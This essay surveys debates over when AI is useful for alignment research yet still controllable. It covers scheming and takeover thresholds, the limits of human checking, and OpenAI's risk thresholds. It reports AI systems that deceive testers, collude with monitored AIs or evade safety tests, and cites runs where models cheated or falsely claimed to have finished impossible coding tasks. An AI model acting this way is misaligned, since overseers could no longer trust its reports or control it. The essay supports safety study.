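One of his examples is a pipeline for using a new model for safety work. Before the model arrives, a team prepares tests of whether it deliberately underperforms, would collude with an AI it is supposed to monitor, or is badly misaligned. The team also sets up the safety work, such as an automated search for weaknesses in other models. When the new model arrives and passes the tests, the team can add it to the pipeline and benefit from its extra ability immediately.

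Hobbhahn mainly argues that if people delay using the earliest AI that can help, they lose the safety progress it could have made, and the next AI is less safe than it could have been. He expects AIs as good as top researchers to make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. Even so, a head start of a few months could let each generation of AI help make the next one safer.

Some things will also take a long time however much AI labour is available. Improving physical security or changing a company's culture can take years. A safety method that needs a lot of computing power may need support from the company's leaders when every other team wants the same chips. One reader trying to set up an organisation for this work told Hobbhahn that the infrastructure alone could take more than two years to build. If that is right, a company that begins at the start of a 12-month crunch time will finish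 too late.

Starting early also has risks. Another reader objected that people might automate the experiments but not the theory, which could speed up AI self-improvement without producing any understanding that would hold for a superintelligence. Hobbhahn agrees that the most conceptual work will be hard to automate. For instance, he expects a completely new approach to interpretability to be much harder for AI to produce than typical capabilities research.

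More recent evidence supports Hobbhahn on usefulness but suggests that the window may be shorter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AIs now seem able to complete easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as the tasks they can complete in the test suite of METR, a group that measures AI agents' abilities, at the same 50% success rate. An AI that is this useful at a lower level of general ability can start on safety pipelines sooner, but it can also speed up capabilities research sooner. The post therefore predicts faster AI progress, which may bring the upper edge nearer in time.

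Cotra agrees with much of Hobbhahn's case. She told 80,000 Hours that people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time" to start. She wants safety organisations to keep testing whether AI can do their work, and she wants people to focus now on the work AI will be slowest to help with, such as stockpiling protective equipment. But she predicts that many tasks that are hard to automate today will become much easier in crunch time.

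That prediction affects when to spend money. Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and she and Wiblin discussed whether it should keep billions of dollars ready to buy AI labour in crunch time. The money might buy far more research then than it would now, but the leading company might keep its best models to itself or charge more than an outside group could pay. Cotra suggests owning chips or shares in chip makers as a partial hedge against high prices, but this would not help if the company refused to sell. The useful period could therefore end sooner for an outside group than for the company's own researchers.

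### Where the three periods come apart

The hypothetical situations below show how "useful now", "crunch time" and "sweet spot" can differ, although all three can sound like names for the same period.

| Situation | Useful now | Crunch time | Sweet spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs safety tests that people designed, and people still lead most AI research | Yes | No | No, if "help greatly" means more than this |
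| AI has automated AI research and does a lot of alignment work under effective controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI has automated AI research, but people cannot get trustworthy alignment work from it | Only for minor tasks | Yes | No |
| Governments hold AI at a controllable level for ten years while it does alignment research | Yes | No | Yes |

Hobbhahn would act in the first situation, where a low k already makes AI useful for a particular task. Someone who waits for crunch time would miss the chance to build the pipelines. In the third situation, crunch time has started but the band is empty, because the AI speeds up capabilities research without producing alignment work that people can use. A planner who treated the start of crunch time as the band's lower edge would wrongly expect useful help with alignment.

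Crunch time and the sweet spot differ most in the ten-year hold. Crunch time requires rapid acceleration and a short deadline, so a successful slowdown ends it. The slowdown also extends the sweet spot, as long as the controls keep working and no other developer pushes ahead.

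## The view that AI able to solve alignment is already too dangerous

Leike, Carlsmith and Cotra all hope that AI will help greatly with alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would already be able to take over. If they are right, no AI can be both capable enough to solve alignment and weak enough to control, and people gain little by holding AI at a controllable level while it does alignment research.

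### What Yudkowsky counts as safe and useful

Yudkowsky made the general case in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can think about as wide a range of things as people can, will kill everyone. One reason is a tradeoff he calls "safe-but-useless". A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later.

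Yudkowsky finds the band empty even with a very loose standard of safety. He would accept an AI that did the necessary work with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which in effect sets r, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe, at about 50%. He thinks ordinary science could solve alignment given 100 years and unlimited retries, but he doubts that people can get it right on the first try with an AI that will kill them if they fail.

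His standard of usefulness is much stricter. He thinks the first developers of AGI must use it for something "pivotal", an action that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His example, which he does not recommend, is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He argues that if people could do something so drastic without AI, they could do it now. So the AI has to work out something that people can't, and he thinks an AI that capable can't be safe just by being weak.

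This standard does not really define k, the threshold for usefulness, as a speed-up. An AI that made alignment research ten times as fast would still fall short of it if another developer built a lethal AI first.

### The case against automated alignment research

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to the plan of having AI do the alignment research. Together with the book's online supplement and other MIRI publications, it gives an argument with these premises:

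- Solving alignment takes general, goal-directed and original thought.
- An AI capable of such thought can also deceive people and seize power.
- Weaker AI can help only with the easier parts of the problem.

The argument that an AI would need originality to solve alignment is based on how little progress people have made. In the supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people who tackle alignment directly usually conclude that they need to understand far more about intelligence and how to build it. Scientists have made only a little progress on that in 70 years, so an AI that solved alignment would have to succeed where they have not.

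Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that an AI able to complete hard tasks such as novel science will, in effect, be acting to achieve goals. They reason that people judge such tasks by their outcomes, and that achieving the outcome means overcoming many new and different obstacles. A summary of their report gives the Manhattan Project and curing cancer as examples of the scale they mean. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. People often remark that ChatGPT does not seem to have goals and that it is bad at long projects. MIRI thinks both shortcomings have the same source, and expects AI to become more goal-directed as it gets better at long projects.

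The same persistence makes the AI dangerous. If an AI is pursuing a goal, a person who tries to correct it or switch it off is one more obstacle, and the skills it uses to get around other obstacles also work on people. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI able to take over might still choose not to, so the argument also needs a reason to expect bad goals. MIRI's reason is that current training methods shape how an AI behaves without reliably giving it the goals its developers want. Good test results would not rule out bad goals, because an AI that had them could behave well until it had a real chance to take over. Developers would therefore need to solve alignment before they could trust an AI to solve it for them.

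Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a fairly unintelligent AI could help with interpretability. But in a passage quoted in *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review of their book, they write that reading some of an AI's thoughts is not a plan for aligning it, just as knowing what happens inside atoms is not a plan for a reactor that won't melt down. Weak systems may also be poor subjects for research. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appear only after an AI starts deliberately acting more aligned than it is. If so, researchers can't observe those problems in systems too weak to deceive anyone. The point stands even if only a few serious problems appear that late.

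### Carlsmith's reply

Suppose ability can be measured on a single scale. Let *d* be the lowest level at which a misaligned AI could take over, and *h* the lowest level at which an AI could solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that d ≤ h. On their view, an AI below *d* is safe but can't solve alignment, and an AI between *d* and *h* is dangerous and still can't.

If *e* is the level of the best human alignment researchers, Carlsmith's claim about AIs able to cause a loss of control can be written as *e* ≤ *d*, meaning that AI will probably be able to help with alignment research by the time it becomes dangerous.

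This claim and MIRI's can both be true if *e* ≤ *d* ≤ *h*. The two sides could still disagree about an AI between *e* and *d*, which matches the best human researchers but can't take over. Carlsmith considers such an AI the alignment MVP, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it has reached the level of people who have mostly failed at alignment.

The usual answer to that objection is that AI could do a very large quantity of research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, imagines 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work. The reply concedes that their task would in one sense be harder than the one people face now, because they would have to align a superintelligence rather than AI not much smarter than themselves.

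Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars spent on alignment research would produce mostly noise, because the field has no way to recognise real progress. If he is right, 25,000 researcher-years might add very little to S, which counts only work that meets a given standard.

Carlsmith also thinks the easier work can achieve more than proponents of this view expect. He thinks automated empirical research could produce evidence of danger, and could test and improve the methods people use to judge conceptual research and detect scheming. The easier work would then be a way to reach the harder work. This works only if the methods remain reliable when people apply them to the harder research, and Yudkowsky would not expect them to.

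Carlsmith's claim about the order also allows *e* and *d* to be equal, in which case AI would become useful and dangerous at the same time. Even if there is a gap, the claim doesn't show that the gap is long or that developers can safely elicit the ability.

The claim itself could also be false. A rogue AI may eventually need to solve alignment for itself, but one that excelled at hacking and manipulation might seize power first and learn alignment later. In that case *d* would be below *e*, and the band would be empty even if expert-level research were enough.

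### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI will be before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI to help in small ways, by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

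People disagree about this view because they disagree about self-improvement. If AI crosses some threshold and then rapidly improves itself, it may go from being too weak to help with alignment to being too strong to control, with little in between. Christiano sees no such threshold. He expects AI to improve AI through ordinary research and development, as people do, and to get better at it gradually.

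Christiano also rejects the idea that AI must do something pivotal. Aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by showing convincingly that unaligned AI is a risk, and by using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. None of these has to save the world by itself. If he is right, k can be much lower than Yudkowsky's standard, and an AI well below *h* may pass.

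He doubts that an AI with research ability must also have the other traits that make an AI dangerous. He thinks early powerful AI will probably carry out large projects by combining skills it learned on small tasks that gave quick feedback, in collaborations that at first include many people. He also thinks AI is more likely to become superhuman at research than at manipulating people, because developers will train it mainly for research, give it research tools and have many AIs work on research together.

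A defender of the MIRI view can answer that someone still has to steer the small tasks towards a solution. If people do this, the research can go only as fast as they can direct it, and if AIs do it, the whole system may be as goal-directed as a single AI would have been. Christiano's picture is therefore most convincing for projects where people can keep setting the direction, and less convincing for projects that need ideas nobody has had yet.

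Christiano agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try, but he denies that they can learn nothing from weaker systems beforehand. For example, they can study deceptive behaviour in those systems. If they never solve deception, they will fail regardless of what other problems exist, but solving it would let them go on to study those problems.

His list is limited as evidence because, as he says, he states most of his disagreements without argument. He also grants Yudkowsky a good deal. He asks why AIs would solve alignment if people can't, and he expects little time between weak AI and very strong AI. In the comments he withdrew a claim that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways. He still argues that AI will speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophic, with people still contributing.

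The critical review of the book disputes the premise about originality more directly. The reviewer is about 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and that they mostly lack the evidence to tell the good ideas from the bad. Getting that evidence would require AI that is very good at predicting which methods will work. The reviewer thinks developers could improve this skill without giving the AI much more desire or ability to steer events, and compares the remaining problem to training an army that won't stage a coup. One commenter objected that this assumes alignment is already solved, since anyone who could guarantee such an army would already know how to align an AI.

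The reviewer admits that neither side can do much better than argue over which past cases are the right comparison. That seems fair, since most of the disagreement about *h* is over how much originality alignment requires, and nobody has measured that.

### Empty, too short or misjudged

People who say that automated alignment research will fail may be making any of three claims about the band of models that are both useful enough for the research and still manageable. Suppose a developer numbers its models in order of strength. The band is empty if model 6 is the last manageable model and model 7 is the first that helps enough. It is too short to use if models 7 and 8 are both useful and manageable, but model 9, which is not manageable, arrives five weeks after model 7. In the third case, the band lasts two years, which is long enough, but the developer misjudges where it ends because faulty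 tests make model 9 look manageable.

More time would help if the band is too short, and better tests would help if people are likely to misjudge it, but neither would help if it is empty. *AGI Ruin* mainly argues that the band is empty, while *The Problem* and the book's supplement also give reasons to think that it is short and that people would misjudge it. Answering one of these claims may not answer the others.

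The best evidence against the view that any AI able to solve alignment is already too dangerous would be an AI that could not take over even if it tried, but that made an advance in alignment which human researchers had sought and failed to find. The advance would also have to keep working in stronger models. An AI that completed long, original projects and readily let people redirect it would be evidence against a link between research ability and dangerous persistence, though weaker evidence if the AI could fake its cooperation.

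However, if "useful" means "able to solve alignment", only a solution can refute the claim that useful AI is already too dangerous. The title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this kind of complaint, which is partly justified here. A pessimist can avoid the complaint by stating in advance which partial results a safe AI could not produce.

The AI systems of 2026 have not yet produced such an advance. The Claude agents that outperformed experienced researchers were working on known, measurable failures, so Yudkowsky and Soares could count the work among the easier parts. The result shows that the band isn't empty if k is set very low, but it is little evidence about a higher k that requires new ideas.

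**AI may not stay both useful and manageable for long.** MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. In Go, AI went in about a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the strongest. Go may be a poor guide to research, though, because every game ends in a clear win or loss and a program can play millions of games against itself. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* accepts that progress may be gradual until AI can do research by itself. The commenter thinks the difficulty is stopping at that useful level, because they expect a jump to superintelligence after it unless someone intervenes.

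Several years of expert-level AI research without a loss of control would count against this claim, as would a developer and its rivals all stopping at that level and staying there. Time spent near that level could greatly reduce the risk. A commenter on *The Problem* guessed that three years with near-human AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

Researchers have used AI for routine alignment work since at least 2025 without a catastrophe, so for that kind of help, AI has already been between the two limits for more than a year. But if the lower limit is expert ability at every part of alignment research, AI has not clearly reached it, and nobody can yet measure how long AI stays between the limits.

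**People will misjudge when AI is both useful and manageable.** MIRI expects the first AIs that try to deceive their testers to be bad at it, which may persuade observers that deception is not a serious threat. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that openly tells its developers it will betray them when it is more capable. The developers blame its training data and train it to stop saying so. Even if developers noticed that an AI's alignment plans were flawed, they would not necessarily know how to make it produce good ones.

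A test can also be informative and still leave too much risk. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Of models that are not scheming, 90% pass the developer's test, but so do 60% of those that are, because many of them recognise the test. If the new model passes, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 14%.

This claim would look weaker if developers repeatedly and correctly predicted which model would first show a dangerous ability, and stopped when test results indicated they should. The evidence so far is mixed. Cotra's surprise at the Hugging Face attack supports the pessimists, but people noticed the attack, and it was not a catastrophe.

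Optimists and pessimists both expect current models to behave well, so the fact that they do doesn't show which side is right. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rates the alignment of current models positively but raises serious concerns about later ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are especially likely when AI goes from less powerful than people to more powerful, because it then has many more ways to act, including ways to hide what it is doing (quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*).

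## The view that human checking sets the lower edge

An AI with no hidden aims can still fail to help with alignment if people can't tell whether its research is right. Some researchers therefore put the lower edge at the point where people can tell an AI's good work from its bad work. On this view, a more capable model is not necessarily closer to the lower edge, since its work may also be harder to check.

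### Whether checking is easier than doing the work

Leike's 2022 plan for an alignment MVP relies on evaluation being easier than generation, so that people can recognise good ideas they could not have produced. In a later post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he called this "a very general principle" and said it also applies to alignment research.

Everyday examples make the principle plausible. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei adds that a team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but almost anyone can quickly see whether the site works. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applies the idea to code written by AI. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, they can check fairly easily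 whether it is real.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the principle in his 2022 post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. His counterexample from computer science is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people get their intuition from puzzles whose solutions happen to be easy to check. The principle is true for those puzzles, but not very informative.

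A commenter replied that people who delegate work can reject any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a clearer one. Another comment gives a supporting example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but confirming that the result has exactly two prime factors is very hard unless whoever did the multiplication also supplies the two primes. People could likewise ask an AI to supply evidence with its results and refuse anything they can't follow, though they would then refuse some good research too.

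Wentworth answered that checking is hard when the checker has to rule out every flaw, especially if someone has tried to hide one. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. He argued that if reviewers were put to death for missing an error, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter responded that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a flaw.

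Both have a point, because usefulness and safety require different things from checking. To raise S, the speed-up of alignment research, checking mainly has to take less effort than doing the work, and researchers can tolerate some missed errors. To keep the chance of catastrophe low, people sometimes need to know that no serious flaw remains. Leike's example of the bug shows only that people can confirm a flaw once an AI has found it. As another reader told the commenter, someone who keeps fixing the problems an AI reports still doesn't know whether any remain.

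Wentworth later suggested that this difference explains much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, not just easier than generation. Wentworth writes that if he believed this too, delegating alignment work to AI would make sense to him.

### A client who cannot judge the expert

Wentworth applied his doubts to alignment in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects that people who hand alignment research to AI will be in much the same position.

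In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Researchers look inside the model and find that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and so trusts the answer. But the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Nobody notices the mistake, so they have no reason to try again.

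Wentworth thinks the best remedy is for the people delegating the work to learn more about alignment themselves. Even partial understanding would help them ask better questions and notice more errors. Clearer software could also help, but its designers would have to know which errors to guard against.

A commenter pointed out that this argument seems to apply to human research too. If people can't recognise good work on alignment, they can't solve the problem by themselves either. Leike made a similar point in 2022, writing that people who couldn't judge an alignment proposal, even with AI help, would also struggle to adopt one from another person. So difficulty in checking is a reason to distrust AI researchers in particular only if their work is harder to check than human work.

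### What people can check it against

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number go up", where researchers try to improve a score. In capabilities research, the score might measure how well a model predicts internet text. In alignment research, it might measure how often a model cheats or flatters its users. The Claude agents that reduced known failures did this kind of work.

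Carlsmith calls work that resembles ordinary physics or biology "normal science". No single score can show whether an experiment in these fields was worth doing or what its results mean, but researchers can run further experiments to test the different predictions that rival interpretations make. Mathematics also helps them evaluate the work, because people are fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging such work.

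"Conceptual research" is the hardest to judge because people can only think and argue about it, with no later result to show who was right. Carlsmith's examples outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements can last a very long time. Within alignment, he includes identifying new threats, setting an overall strategy and building the argument that a particular system is safe.

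Research can be theoretical without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity made predictions that physicists could test, so Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual. Research can also stop being conceptual when a test becomes available. As models have improved, researchers can now run experiments on questions about deception that they could once only discuss.

If people's ability to check sets the lower edge, each kind of work has its own lower edge. AI may already be useful for raising a trustworthy score while its strategic arguments are still of little use. Even when there is a score, someone has to decide whether it measures the right thing, and that decision can be partly conceptual.

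How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major advances that experiments can't test, although he expects people to need such advances on the way to superintelligence. If people needed a lot of AI help with conceptual research just to build an MVP, the plan would risk being circular, because that help would have to come from an AI that was not yet an MVP.

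### Judging a result or the process behind it

People can judge a textbook on string theory by reading it, or by asking who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and observes that people usually use both. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper normally has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. If an AI wrote the same paper, the researcher may lack that evidence, and so may have to read it more closely.

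People can get evidence about the process by seeing how an AI behaves on tasks they can check, then working out whether it will behave the same way on tasks they can't. Carlsmith imagines training an AI to imitate a top researcher called Bob. If people had good evidence that the AI would still imitate Bob well on new problems, they could trust its work about as much as they trust Bob's. Interpretability could provide further evidence, but a scheming AI might act like Bob only while people were testing it.

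AI can also help people judge the output, for example by splitting a large question into smaller ones. Carlsmith doubts that this can always make up for missing expertise. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, even if each considered only a small part of it. But the alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and experts should find its work much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

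Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies' need to solve similar problems in other fields. An AI that designs cancer treatments or business strategies has little value if nobody can tell whether its ideas are good. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve evaluation, and capabilities research will slow down if they fail. But the solutions may come too late for alignment if AI automates capabilities research before it automates the other sciences.

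### How research without sabotage can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the danger remains even if no AI is trying to undermine the research. They are concerned with research that makes a convincing but incorrect case that the next agent is safe. They set aside cases where people and AIs fail to align the next agent and know it.

The research is meant to produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely it is, given all the evidence, that the next agent is not scheming. It could be a formal argument, a report or one person's judgement. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming is actually scheming.

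Producing such an assessment requires what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, for instance, even if they can't write down exact rules. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed, so that asking more people doesn't necessarily help. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists wrongly agreed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

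Measuring alignment is one of these tasks. Developers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful AI, which lines of research to pursue, and how to combine the findings.

Even tasks that look routine involve judgements of this kind. An AI that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide what to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the response. People may not notice these small decisions, even though they affect what the study appears to show. Later, AIs may also invent the measures that other AIs try to score well on. A hidden flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

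### Ten studies with a shared flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if the uncertainty reported for each study in it is accurate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming and commissions ten studies to find out. Each study is certain to clear an agent that is not scheming and has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing one that is. All ten clear the agent.

If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a scheming agent is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The developer's estimated probability that the agent is scheming then falls from 20% to about one in 40 billion.

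Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies share a flaw that makes them judge any scheming agent safe. They might all depend on the same mistaken theory of why AIs behave as they do, the kind of case Bowkis and colleagues describe. If each study has about a 5.3% chance of misleading the developer when the shared flaw is absent, its overall chance of doing so is still 10%. But the chance that all ten mislead the developer is now slightly over 5%, about 500 million times higher than before.

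| Studies that clear the agent | Chance it is scheming, if the studies are independent | Chance it is scheming, with the possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 41 |
| 2 | 1 in 401 | 1 in 77 |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 81 |

Because the studies may share a flaw, the last eight lower the estimate only from 1 in 77 to 1 in 81. A hundred more of the same kind would make almost no difference. One more study with an independent method and the same 10% chance of misleading would lower the estimate to about 1 in 800. So a developer who wants more certainty should look for a different kind of evidence, even though AI makes it easy to produce more of the same kind.

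It is hard to know what the studies share. Two papers that use the same interpretability method are obviously connected, but less visible connections can come from the AIs' training or the reviewers' biases. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't may fail at once. Safety engineers sometimes map such dependencies in networks of probabilities, which helps with the connections they know about. A developer could instead rely on a few key studies, but if an AI chooses them, the developer has to trust its choice.

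### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors to be harder to find in automated research than in human research. These reasons answer the objection that poor checking would be just as bad for human research, since human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes.

One reason is what they call optimisation pressure. When developers train an AI on people's approval, the AI learns to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 errors and reviewers can spot 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the research is much better, but reviewers now find nothing wrong with it even though 20 errors remain. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people can train an AI to write plans they think would work by reading its plans and approving the ones they like. Training an AI to carry out a year-long plan is much harder.

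AIs may also make "alien" mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI might store a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never think to look for it. Models can also pick up subtler clues, including signs of who wrote a text.

Another reason is that AI research may be more correlated than human research. Copies of one model have the same training, so a thousand of them may have the same blind spot. A larger volume of research is also harder to check, because the evidence can contain more complicated connections and hurried reviewers miss more. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

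Some of these reasons matter less at the lower edge. Arguments that humans can't understand matter most for AI well above human level, and Leike expects his team to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher. Reviewers can also learn to look for alien mistakes once they have seen a few. Optimisation pressure is a harder problem, because the AI can be trained against whatever errors reviewers learn to notice, leaving only the ones they still miss.

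Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from April 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results are evidence that AIs produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but only weak evidence about errors that experts would miss, because errors like these are relatively easy to catch at present. Bowkis and colleagues do not show that automated research already has more hidden errors than human research.

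### Why trial and error may not be enough

Science has often recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, correct their errors less reliably.

Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research lacks a safe way to make this correction. A capabilities researcher with a bad idea will usually see a disappointing score and can try something else. But a developer whose safety assessment is too optimistic may discover the error only after deploying a misaligned AI, when it could be too late to try again.

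People can still learn from agents too weak to do serious harm, as Christiano argued against Yudkowsky. But they have to judge whether those lessons apply to a stronger agent, and they may judge that poorly too.

### Two possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AIs must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. For example, they could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a test that reveals whether a new model is honest.

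This could work if both tasks require a deep understanding of how models behave. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI may learn to predict the tests without learning much about honesty. People would also struggle to find out whether the skill had carried over, because they would have to judge the difficult task directly. AIs already write well, but that doesn't prove that skills carry over this way. Good writing is hard to define, but people can recognise it, so developers can train for it directly.

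A detailed theory of how AIs generalise from their training might let developers predict when a skill will carry over. Without such a theory, developers need a better way to judge AIs' work on difficult tasks.

The other proposed remedy, "scalable oversight", aims to provide this by using AI to extend people's ability to supervise. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue about a claim until they reach a narrow disagreement that a person can settle. Other methods split a hard question into parts, have people or AIs answer each part, and combine the answers.

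Some parts will still be hard to judge. For example, a person might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent, and experts could disagree. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Combining the answers may be an even greater problem. Unlike a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if the premises are true and the steps are valid, a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, a person could correctly judge that each had a 10% chance of being misleading, and still reach a far too confident conclusion by treating them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle this well. They suggest measuring how much new methods help non-experts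 on tasks that only experts can mark.

### When checking limits the speed-up

Checking that takes a lot of human time limits how useful AI can be, even if the checking is perfect. Suppose a research project takes 50 weeks, 10 of which go to checking. AI can speed up only the other 40 weeks of work.

| Speed of the other work, compared with before | Time for the project | Speed-up, S |
|---|---|---|
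| 1 time | 50 weeks | 1 |
| 10 times | 14 weeks | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 10.4 weeks | 4.8 |
| Instant | 10 weeks | 5 |

The speed-up can't exceed fivefold, however capable the model is. If alignment research has to go ten times as fast to keep pace with capabilities research, improving the model's research won't be enough. The group will have to speed up its checking, by hiring more of the field's few experts or finding better methods.

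A stronger model can reduce the speed-up. If its work is so unfamiliar that checking takes 20 weeks instead of 10, the limit falls from 5 to 2.5. S therefore does not always rise as models improve, and a developer may get more useful research from a weaker model whose work people understand.

Spot checks would save time. If people check one project in five, chosen at random, they spend an average of two weeks per project on checking, and the limit rises to 25. But if 10 projects out of 100 contain a serious error, reviewers will miss eight of the errors on average, even if they find the error in every project they check. That is too many if a single error could lead the developer to deploy a dangerous AI.

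Spot checks work better when all the projects share a flaw that people can recognise, because the first project they check will reveal it. If no one can recognise the flaw, checking all 100 projects won't help, and reviewers need better methods of judgement. More checking time is valuable when errors are recognisable but scattered across the projects.

Developers therefore still face Cotra's dilemma of either checking everything slowly or risking an AI takeover. She told 80,000 Hours that a crucial step is working out how to combine control, alignment and interpretability so that people feel good about relying on AI's work. In Carlsmith's terms, developers would then rely less on judging each output and more on judging the process that produced it. They would keep more of the speed AI offers, but they would first need evidence that the process was trustworthy, and people would also have to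 check that evidence if AIs had produced it.

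## Whether danger belongs to the model or to the whole system

People disagree about the upper limit in much the same way. Some define it by what a model could do in the hands of its most dangerous user, so they would give it the same rating whether ten researchers use it on an isolated computer or anyone can download it. Others define it by what the whole system of model, users, permissions, safeguards and scale is likely to do. OpenAI's policy combines the two by rating a model on its abilities but basing the decision to release it on its safeguards.

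### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. "High" abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". "Critical" abilities could open up a "qualitatively new threat vector", a route to severe harm unlike any before.

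| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with tools and no human help |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or carries out a new kind of attack given only a goal |
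| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

A model that reaches High in the biological or cyber category needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

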